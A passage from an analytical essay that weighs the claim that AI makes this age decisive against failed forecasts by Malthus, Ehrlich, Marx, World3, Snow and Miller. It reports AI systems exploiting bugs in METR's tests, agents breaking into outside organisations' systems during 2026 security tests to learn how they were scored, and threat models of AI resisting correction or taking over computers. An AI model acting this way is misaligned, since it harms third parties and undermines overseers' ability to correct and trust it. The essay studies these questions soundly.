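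Defenders have mostly responded with weaker claims. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but says that AI could still gain dangerous abilities quickly.

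Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that copies of one AI are not like extra researchers. A company staffed by copies of one brilliant engineer would share all her blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement between people who think differently. The co-author replied that copies can retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that hires ever more people must eventually hire worse ones. Both effects are real, but nobody has measured them for AI. A reader also corrected the paper's interval for the return to research, which came from an earlier study. The correct interval is 0.82 to 2.42, which includes 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

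Retreating to a weaker claim makes the mechanism more believable, but the weaker claim doesn't by itself show that this age is decisive. Ten years of progress in one year would be dangerous, but it would not settle humanity's long-run future unless something made the result permanent. Loss of control might do that.

### How people could lose control

Good saw this possibility himself. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention "that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The full sentence appears in a book extract on Bookmate, but the quotations site organism.earth omits the condition.

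The modern argument starts from how companies train AI. They reward a system for behaving well rather than writing in its goals directly, so it may learn a goal that earned rewards in training but differs from the one they intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal, so a system that understands its situation may resist correction, and it will succeed if it is capable enough.

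The first mechanism would make the second more dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much as AI does. Larger jumps between models would give people fewer chances to learn from moderate failures, and an AI with the wrong goals could corrupt every AI it helped to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

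There is good evidence for the first part of the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests, a simple case of a system earning a reward in a way its makers did not want. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had exceeded their authority during security tests and broken into outside organisations' computer systems. METR investigated the largest of these incidents and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

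The evidence that people could not correct such a system is much weaker. The agents overreached on tasks that people had given them, and there is little sign that they had lasting aims of their own. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some of its training. These incidents show that safeguards can fail with capable systems in real conditions, which people who gave earlier warnings could only suppose. They also show that, so far, people have been able to intervene after a failure.

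### Malthus and Ehrlich

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population grows by multiplication when nothing checks it, while food supply grows at best by addition. He started with seven million people in Britain and enough food to feed them. If the population doubled every 25 years and the food supply grew in each period by only enough for another seven million, there would be 112 million people after a century and food for 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and later marriage to keep Britain from ever reaching 112 million people, so most people would always be poor.

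Much of this was sound. The population of the United States was doubling about every 25 years, and in farming societies before his time, population growth had often pushed down wages. But farmers then raised their output far faster than he thought possible, with better methods, new land and eventually artificial fertiliser. He also expected higher wages to lead to earlier marriages and larger families, but in the long run richer parents had fewer children.

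The biologist Paul Ehrlich used much the same mechanism in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and added a deadline. He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Part of the argument again held, since the world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and feeding it took an enormous increase in food production. Famines did occur in the 1970s, including in Ethiopia and Bangladesh, but on a far smaller scale than he predicted.

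Ehrlich underrated how far new varieties of wheat and rice could offset population growth. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, so the offset had already begun when his book appeared. A hostile article in Human Progress (2023), which compares Ehrlich with Yudkowsky, says that the efficiency of farming tripled while the world's population doubled. Birth rates also fell over the following decades. Alarm about population contributed to coercive policies in India and China, but births fell in many countries without such policies too.

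The same article objects that Yudkowsky assumes intelligence has no diminishing returns. That objection is weaker against recent work on the AI loop, whose equations are mainly about diminishing returns. But a forecaster can include diminishing returns and still underestimate them.

### Marx and World3

Marx's mechanism was more elaborate. In his theory only labour creates profit, but competition forces every capitalist to spend more on machines. The rate of profit is

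rate of profit = surplus ÷ (machines and materials + wages)

In an example from *Capital*, surplus value and wages are both 100. As spending on machines and materials rises from 100 to 400, the rate of profit falls from 50% to 20%. Marx expected large firms to absorb small ones, machines to put people out of work, and the workers' growing misery to end in revolution.

As Marx expected, large firms came to dominate many industries and economic crises kept returning. But wages in the industrial countries rose over the long run, and workers formed unions, won the vote and obtained laws on working hours, unemployment and old age. Marx knew about some of the forces working against his predictions. He described the English factory laws at length and listed influences that counteract the fall in profits, but he still expected profits to fall in the end. His followers helped organise the workers'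 parties that made capitalism easier to live under.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, is a different sort of case because it did not claim to predict which of its scenarios would happen. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its standard run, industry uses up the most accessible resources and has to spend more and more on extracting the rest, until production and population collapse during the twenty-first century. But they ran many scenarios, and some ended in stability because people limited growth in time. They presented the scenarios as consequences of different assumptions.

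Critics complained that World3 left out prices, which rise when something is scarce and encourage people to use less of it or find a substitute. A group at the University of Sussex found that modest, continuous improvements in technology could prevent the collapse in the model. Meadows and her colleagues doubted that such improvements could go on indefinitely. More recently, Graham Turner and Gaya Herrington found that real data had stayed close to some of the scenarios. This is weak evidence of a coming collapse, because the scenarios look much alike during growth and separate clearly only around the peak, which in the standard run comes early in this century. World3 should not be counted as either a failed prophecy or a success.

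Coherent mechanisms are therefore common among the secular forecasts that failed, and having one makes the AI claim only slightly more probable. Malthus and Marx recognized that offsets were possible but misjudged how strong they would be, and someone estimating λ and β could easily make the same kind of mistake.

### What the AI story may leave out

A limited supply of chips is the most obvious possible offset. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5 times in one study of the early stage of training. Some of this improvement may therefore come from ideas that work only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress would eventually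 stop too, even with a million brilliant AI researchers.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would leave more of them waiting for results. An attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive, so it is unclear how serious this limit is. Good training data may also run short, although AI might help produce it.

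Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one and couldn't improve the other, the total needed would fall by half and then stop falling. The resulting spurt of rapid progress could look, for a year or so, like the start of an explosion.

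Power and politics could slow the loop from outside. Local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion cancelled over three years. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds that two well-known scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out organised opposition of this kind. In these scenarios, people hand over work, culture and government to AI until they have little influence left, and every feedback makes the danger worse. Jedlička thinks conflict and resistance are likely to begin before the technology arrives, because people react to what they expect.

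This is very close to what Marx got wrong, and it is a strong criticism of any scenario in which society does not respond. But resistance would not necessarily bring AI under control. A country that feared falling behind a rival might speed up, and a conflict over AI could do lasting damage. Governments might also have only months to respond to a self-sustaining acceleration, whereas farmers and parents adjusted to population growth over decades.

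Most of these offsets would delay powerful AI without refuting the claim that it makes this age decisive. If a chip shortage postponed powerful AI by 20 years, the claim would survive as long as that date still fell within the age people call decisive. Ehrlich's forecast, by contrast, required food production to fall behind population growth within a decade. The looser timing makes the AI claim harder to refute, but a Marxist could also appeal to delay after every decade in which the revolution failed to come. That defence has value only if the causal mechanism passes tests in the meantime.

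### Testing the links before the end

The first mechanism can pass or fail such tests sooner than Marx's could. Companies could publish how much they spend on AI researchers, human researchers and experiments, or give teams different models at random and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would need. If each extra point on the ECI raised research productivity by much more than 15%, the case for an acceleration would be much stronger. If the gain stayed near 9% through several generations of models that did most of the research themselves, the case would weaken.

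Malthus and Ehrlich could have run comparable checks on harvests and birth rates, and India's wheat figures were an early sign that Ehrlich's forecast was likely to be wrong. Defenders of the AI case have the advantage of having named a threshold and its approximate value in advance, but the companies own the data and often use their own staff or models to produce the ratings.

The second mechanism can only partly be tested this way. Researchers can check whether present systems learn unintended goals, exceed their authority or try to avoid correction, and the incidents of 2026 provide some of the answers. They can't safely check whether a far more capable system would succeed in resisting everyone, because an experiment that confirmed it would cause the disaster. A system that lets people correct it now may do so because it has the right goals or because it is too weak to resist, and its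 behaviour could look the same in both cases.

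## Does endorsement by technical experts set the AI case apart?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about self-improving AI, so outsiders often judge the claim by who believes it. The believers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI and who both warn that AI could kill everyone. William Miller, by contrast, whose followers expected Christ to return by 1844, was a farmer who worked out the timing from the Bible by himself.

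Experts also endorsed many of the secular forecasts that failed. Green and Armstrong made expert endorsement one of the criteria for selecting their 26 environmental alarms, so every alarm they judged a failure had it. Even allowing for their harsh grading, expert endorsement seems to be common among false alarms. How much expert endorsement supports the AI claim depends on what the experts have endorsed and whether their expertise covers it.

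### What experts have put their names to

Some experts say that AI will transform the economy, some that it could cause extinction, and a few that this is the decisive period. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1% over two centuries could have signed it.

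In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement. According to the Center for AI Safety, they included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, but also religious leaders and politicians.

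*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter whose signers all worked for leading AI companies, warned of "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, according to Fortune (2026).

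The signers agreed on less than one might expect from their number. Zvi Mowshowitz collected comments from them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thought that people must coordinate one to survive. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, complained that the wording hid a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. Organisers usually have to weaken a statement to get more people to sign it, and Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, accepted that its reference to "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous.

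*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) offers more argument. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They think an intelligence explosion could be "the most consequential technological development in history", and that it could lead to extinction or give one state or company power that nobody else could check. But they call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed, and say that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion. They also allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. They treat an explosion as a serious possibility but do not say how probable it is.

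A few experts have come closer to claiming that AI makes this age decisive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

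Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the shortest deadline. He announced on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence" for the world people end up living in. The headline of ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) makes the stronger claim that next year's choices will decide humanity's future.

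Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced it two days earlier, after working with Claude. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. If so, it is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but almost no evidence about whether people could recover from a year of bad decisions.

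Thousands of people have signed statements about AI risk, but anything close to the claim that AI makes this age decisive has come only from individuals, in interviews, posts and essays.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys can reach researchers who would never sign a letter. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI research venues, for the fourth round of the best-known survey series. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people, about 10%, replied. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, analysed the remaining 1,580 answers, and published the results in September 2026.

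The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Either outcome would settle humanity's future, so the question comes closer than most open letters do to the claim that AI makes this age decisive. But the general version of the question sets no date, so a researcher who fears a catastrophe in the twenty-third century could give the same answer as one who fears it next year.

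The wording also changes the answers. In the 2022 survey, according to Fortune, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question named loss of control over AI as the cause. A catastrophe from one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. In the latest round, different wordings of what sounds like much the same achievement, the automation of all human work, produced median dates 56 years apart. Many respondents probably had no worked-out estimate before being asked for one.

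The low response rate adds more doubt. If 51% of the tenth who replied gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The extremes are unlikely, but nobody knows what the other nine-tenths think. AI Impacts also believes that it reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less in those venues. People at these companies know the most about the newest models and have the most money at stake in them.

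Other surveys show that researchers are worried and divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by Cybernews, an online publication. About 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

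IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, convened by researchers at MIT, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

### Experts who disagree

Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who dismisses the fear that AI will cause human extinction as nonsense. He knows neural networks as well as they do, so that knowledge can't settle the matter. He argues that language models learn mostly from text and have no working model of the physical world, so they can't plan as people do, or even as cats do. He also thinks that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and that engineers can build AI to pursue the goals they choose within limits they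 set.

Recent results in mathematics and software are evidence against the prediction that language models would stall early, but they hardly test LeCun's point about the physical world. His argument about domination seems weaker after the largest of the 2026 break-ins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how a test was scored, so AI can evidently do harm in pursuit of a narrow task without any drive to dominate.

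The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus often appears on the same side as LeCun, because he considers present systems unreliable and far from human understanding. But in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Although his doubts about capability make an intelligence explosion seem less likely to him, he worries that people will rely on AI that doesn't deserve their trust.

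The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be as transformative as electricity, but deny that this makes the next few years decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect the change to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power to change the world, which people can give or withhold. If they are right, society will have time to notice and correct its mistakes.

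Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals and banks better than it fits AI research, where companies handed much of the coding to AI within about a year and didn't need a regulator's permission. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while the rest of the economy adapted slowly. It would still have to spread beyond those companies to decide humanity's future, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have many chances to stop it at that stage.

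They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, which leaves only personal judgement. Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

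### What C. P. Snow knew

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, told an audience of American scientists that they had to choose between the risk that came with an agreement to stop nuclear tests and the certainty of what would happen without one. He said that China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years at most, and that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He added that he was saying this as responsibly as he could.

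China tested its first bomb less than four years later, but no nuclear weapon has exploded outside a test since 1945. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground, which is a weak reason to say Snow's forecast no longer applied. France and China stayed out of the treaty, testing continued underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled during the 1960s.

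Snow had trained in chemistry and physics and had directed technical personnel at Britain's wartime Ministry of Labour. This prepared him very well to judge how hard it is to make plutonium and how many engineers a state needs to build a bomb. He called these matters "engineering truth". But he based his prediction that bombs would explode on "statistical truth". He argued that if enough states make enough weapons, some will go off through accident, folly or madness.

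That is correct in the long run, as long as the yearly risk doesn't dwindle towards zero, but it gives no date. If the chance of an explosion in any year is p, then

P(at least one explosion in ten years) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A risk of 1% a year gives a chance of about 10% over the decade. To be even 99% sure, Snow would have needed a risk of about 37% a year, and he could not have got that figure from physics or the civil service. He had good reason to worry, since four weeks after the speech an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. But he was as certain about how governments and air crews would behave as he was about plutonium.

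AI researchers are in a similar position. They have some advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups were far too doubtful, though the experts less so. In the same tournament, the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters at about 0.4%. The experts' better forecast on the mathematics question is a reason to trust them somewhat more about capabilities, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about extinction.

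Whether this age is decisive depends on how governments, armies, companies and voters respond to AI, and on what later generations could undo. People learn little about these things from training neural networks. Specialists in politics also have a poor record on such questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that they predicted events in their own specialities no better than well-informed outsiders. Chan and colleagues include an economist and a philosopher, which gives them a better mix of expertise than most groups of signatories, but no profession has a proven record of recognising decisive ages.

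### How independent is the agreement?

If each of the 22 people named on the September paper independently doubled the odds that its conclusions are right, together they would multiply the odds by about four million. If all 22 relied on the same evidence and added nothing to it, the odds would only double. They do share much of their evidence. They take their figures for how much research AI now does from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their estimate that AI is nearing the threshold for an explosion from Cunningham and colleagues. An expert who checks an argument and finds no flaw adds something, so the right factor is more than two, but probably much closer to two than to four million.

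People also choose their fields, and anyone who thought in 2015 that AI was a passing fashion was unlikely to be running an AI laboratory ten years later. This effect can be strong. In a 2009 survey, about 72% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers in general. The specialists may know the arguments better, but many of them presumably took up the subject because they already believed in God.

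Signatures on the July letter may show something similar. Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Technical knowledge can't differ that much between the three companies. The gap more likely reflects whom each company hires and what its leaders encourage, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and included people in non-technical jobs, and employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter.

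Financial interests are a further reason for caution, because investors like to hear that a company is about to build the most powerful technology in history. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* pointed out that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing. But people who play down the danger have interests too. The newsletter Platformer observed that the policy proposals in an essay on AI by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, closely matched Meta's commercial needs.

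### Statements that cost something

A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when the person who gives it loses by it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. If he is right about the executives, they understate their fear in public, whereas the marketing explanation predicts that they would exaggerate it.

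These acts are good evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct. Failed prophets have often been sincere too, and some of Miller's followers left their crops in the fields in 1844.

Late converts tell us more because they once held the opposite view and can say what changed their minds. Bengio used to think that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months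 a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

Outsiders can examine both reasons, which they could not do with a vision. But many of the researchers who became alarmed in 2023 were reacting to the same few products, ChatGPT above all, so their conversions are not independent either. The press is also more likely to report that a famous scientist has become frightened than that one has gradually stopped worrying.

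Another test is what the companies are willing to give up. In a second essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei offered to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Two weeks is a short delay, so the offer is weak evidence of how much danger Amodei sees. He might offer no more even if he were terrified, since he also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

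### Forecasters who are also builders

The Millerites had no way to hasten the Second Coming, and no better view of it than their neighbours had. Many of the people who predict an AI transformation are building it, and they use new models before the public does. Builders can also help their own forecasts come true, as chip makers did when they planned around Moore's law. A rich company that predicts its next product is partly describing what it plans to make.

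Unlike the Millerites, AI experts are helping to build what they predict, which makes the arrival of much more capable AI more believable. It gives less support to the claim that the arrival will be decisive. Marxists also worked to bring about what they predicted, but taking power in Russia did not give them a classless society. AI companies can decide what to build, but they have far less control over what the rest of the world does with it.

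Building AI while warning against it also looks odd. Zuckerberg wrote that he could not understand why anyone who believed AI would take most people's jobs and much of their relevance "would rush to build that future". Perhaps the builders don't believe their own warnings. They usually answer that a rival would build AI anyway, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone.

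That answer is convenient for people who profit from carrying on, but this doesn't prove bad faith. Snow respected the scientists who made the atomic bomb because, until 1944, they thought the Nazis might make one first. He also thought they had stepped onto a "moral escalator" without knowing whether they could get off. The scientists built the weapon even though they feared it, and they were right that it would work.

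## Does it matter that AI forecasts rest on no revelation and fix no date?

The last of the four disanalogies is that AI forecasters appeal to no revelation and name no fixed day. This clearly separates them from a preacher who says that God told him the date, but William Miller never said that. Though no expert, he calculated that Christ would return in about 1843, published every step, and challenged his audience to find an error. He wrote that only "scripture evidence, or facts well attested" satisfied him, according to *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, a history by the Adventist writer LeRoy Froom.

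### Miller's sum

Miller began with a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto two thousand three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." In *Evidence from Scripture and History of the Second Coming of Christ*, a collection of his lectures, he took the cleansing to mean the Second Coming and each day to mean a year. He had biblical precedents for counting this way. In the Book of Numbers, for example, God makes the Israelites suffer forty years for the forty days they spent searching the land.

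He also needed a starting point. The next chapter of Daniel describes seventy weeks between an order to rebuild Jerusalem and the death of the Messiah. Seventy weeks are 490 days, or 490 years by Miller's rule. The Persian king Artaxerxes gave such an order to the priest Ezra in 457 BC, and Miller believed that Jesus died in AD 33. Because 457 and 33 add up to exactly 490, he thought he had proved the rule. He then argued that the 2,300 days began at the same moment as the seventy weeks, and subtracted:

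2,300 − 457 = 1843

Miller's date of 1843 is a year too early because AD 1 came straight after 1 BC, with no year zero between them. From 457 BC to AD 1 is 457 years, and the remaining 1,843 of the 2,300 years end in 1844. Interpreters before Miller had usually made the same mistake, as *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* points out. The mistake also spoils his proof, since 490 years from 457 BC end in AD 34, a year after his date for the crucifixion.

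But correct arithmetic would only have moved the failure to 1844. The fault was in the premises, and people said so at the time. *Two Thousand Three Hundred Days*, a chapter on Miller's calculations, lists four objections:

- The days may simply be days.
- Cleansing a sanctuary is not the end of the world.
- Nothing shows that the 2,300 days begin with the seventy weeks.
- Even if they do, nobody knows which royal order starts the count.

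*Supplementary Evidence in Support of 457 B.C. as the Starting Date* (Shea, 2001), an Adventist defence of Miller's choice, names four orders that could mark the start of the 2,300 years. One is a letter that Artaxerxes gave to Nehemiah thirteen years after his order to Ezra. Counting from that letter would have moved Miller's answer to 1856. Miller also considered two earlier starting points but rejected them because the 2,300 years would then have ended in 1697 or 1762, both already past.

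Miller also believed that Daniel's visions had been right about everything so far, including the empires of Persia, Greece and Rome, and concluded that the rest would come true on time. Most scholars now date these visions to the 160s BC, when Persia had already fallen and Greek kings ruled the region. On that dating, much of what Miller took for successful prediction described events that had already happened. They think the verse about the sanctuary concerns Antiochus IV, a Syrian king who had just desecrated the Temple. Miller knew of the Antiochus reading and rejected it.

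Miller also reached 1843 by other calculations. In one, he read a threat in Leviticus to punish Israel "seven times" as seven years of 360 days, counted each of the 2,520 days as a year, and started from 677 BC. Life Assurance Ministries' *William Miller His Methods and Message* (2025) objects that the Hebrew has no word for "times" and that the verse concerns the punishment's severity, not its length. In another, he counted 1,335 years from AD 508. The Bible contains many numbers and history many events to count them from, so it was easy to find several sums with the same answer, and their agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked.

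Miller also had outside critics. In March 1843 the New York Daily Tribune gave a whole issue to explaining and criticising his views, according to the University of Virginia Library's *The Second Coming 1843*.

### A date from a dream

The Rapture prediction of September 2025 was based on a reported dream rather than a calculation. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) traces it to Joshua Mhlakela, a South African who said that Jesus had appeared to him in 2018 and promised to come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. Mhlakela added that the chaos afterwards would prevent the 2026 football World Cup. The prediction spread on TikTok, and some believers reportedly sold their homes and cars.

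People who doubted Miller could check his reasoning by looking up the order of Artaxerxes or asking a Hebrew scholar about Leviticus, while those who doubted Mhlakela could only distrust him or wait. Reasoning in public is an advantage because other people can find the mistakes before the date arrives, but it made Miller's prediction no more accurate than Mhlakela's.

How much the absence of revelation should count again depends on which failed predictions AI forecasts are compared with. An essay from the Social Science Research Council mentions a list of more than 200 public announcements that the end of the world was near, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. If nine in ten of these relied on a vision or a sacred text, the absence of both would have a Bayes factor of at most 10. Ehrlich and Snow, however, made wrong forecasts without relying on revelation. Hardly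 any of the technological scares that Landau-Taylor describes relied on a vision or a sacred text either, so in a comparison with those scares the factor is about 1.

### What takes the place of Daniel

Miller took a number, applied a rule that turned it into years, and read off a date. The main method behind Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI, called biological anchors, is similar. As Karnofsky explains in *AI Timelines* (2021), it estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that people do, and when that would be cheap enough for somebody to try. Its inputs include real prices and measurements, but the result is a date for powerful AI only if a model of that size, trained in that way, could do those tasks. Like Miller's rule that "a day is a year", this premise connects something people can calculate with the event they want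 to predict.

METR's chart covers tasks that a computer can score, so extending its results to the whole of a researcher's job requires a similar premise. The claim that AI makes this age decisive also depends on the premise that very capable AI would settle humanity's future permanently.

AI researchers can test premises about capability by building larger models and seeing what they can do. Naam did something like this when he compared benchmarks with real work at AI companies and found that they differed. Miller could test his rule only against past events that he chose himself. AI forecasters can also drop a premise that fails, whereas Miller wrote that he had never dared to go "one step beyond revelation".

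Karnofsky combined several methods, and they disagreed:

| Method | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Age of the field and investment in it | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

The spread makes the overall estimate less impressive than Miller's three calculations, which all gave the same year. But the spread is also a mild sign that nobody adjusted the methods until they agreed.

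### What a timeline claims

Karnofsky spreads the probability of transformative AI over several periods rather than putting it all on one date. If we treat his overall estimate as exact, it gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, 40% between then and 2060, 17% later this century, and 33% after 2100 or never.

Miller was vaguer about the date than people remember. He put "about the year 1843" in the title of his book and, when pressed, gave a period from 21 March 1843 to 21 March 1844, according to Christianity Today. His follower Samuel Snow worked out the famous date, 22 October 1844, which Miller accepted somewhat reluctantly. Still, Miller was sure that Christ would come within his period, whereas Karnofsky put the chance that transformative AI would not come this century at one in three.

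Some religious writers gave no date. Alexander Campbell, a contemporary of Miller, was careful not to propose one, and his journal, *The Millennial Harbinger*, ran to about forty volumes. Lists of failed prophecies are unlikely to include him, because he set no date that could pass and prove him wrong. Such lists therefore make fixed dates look more typical of false prophecy than they are, and the lack of a date is little evidence that a claim is true.

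Some AI forecasts are less cautious than Karnofsky's. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises two publications from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and others and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says they assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This summary is harsh, since the scenario has two endings and the book's title begins with a condition. But Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, did say in September 2026 that "it's going to happen", referring to superintelligence, unless people deliberately stop it.

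### How a probability can lose support

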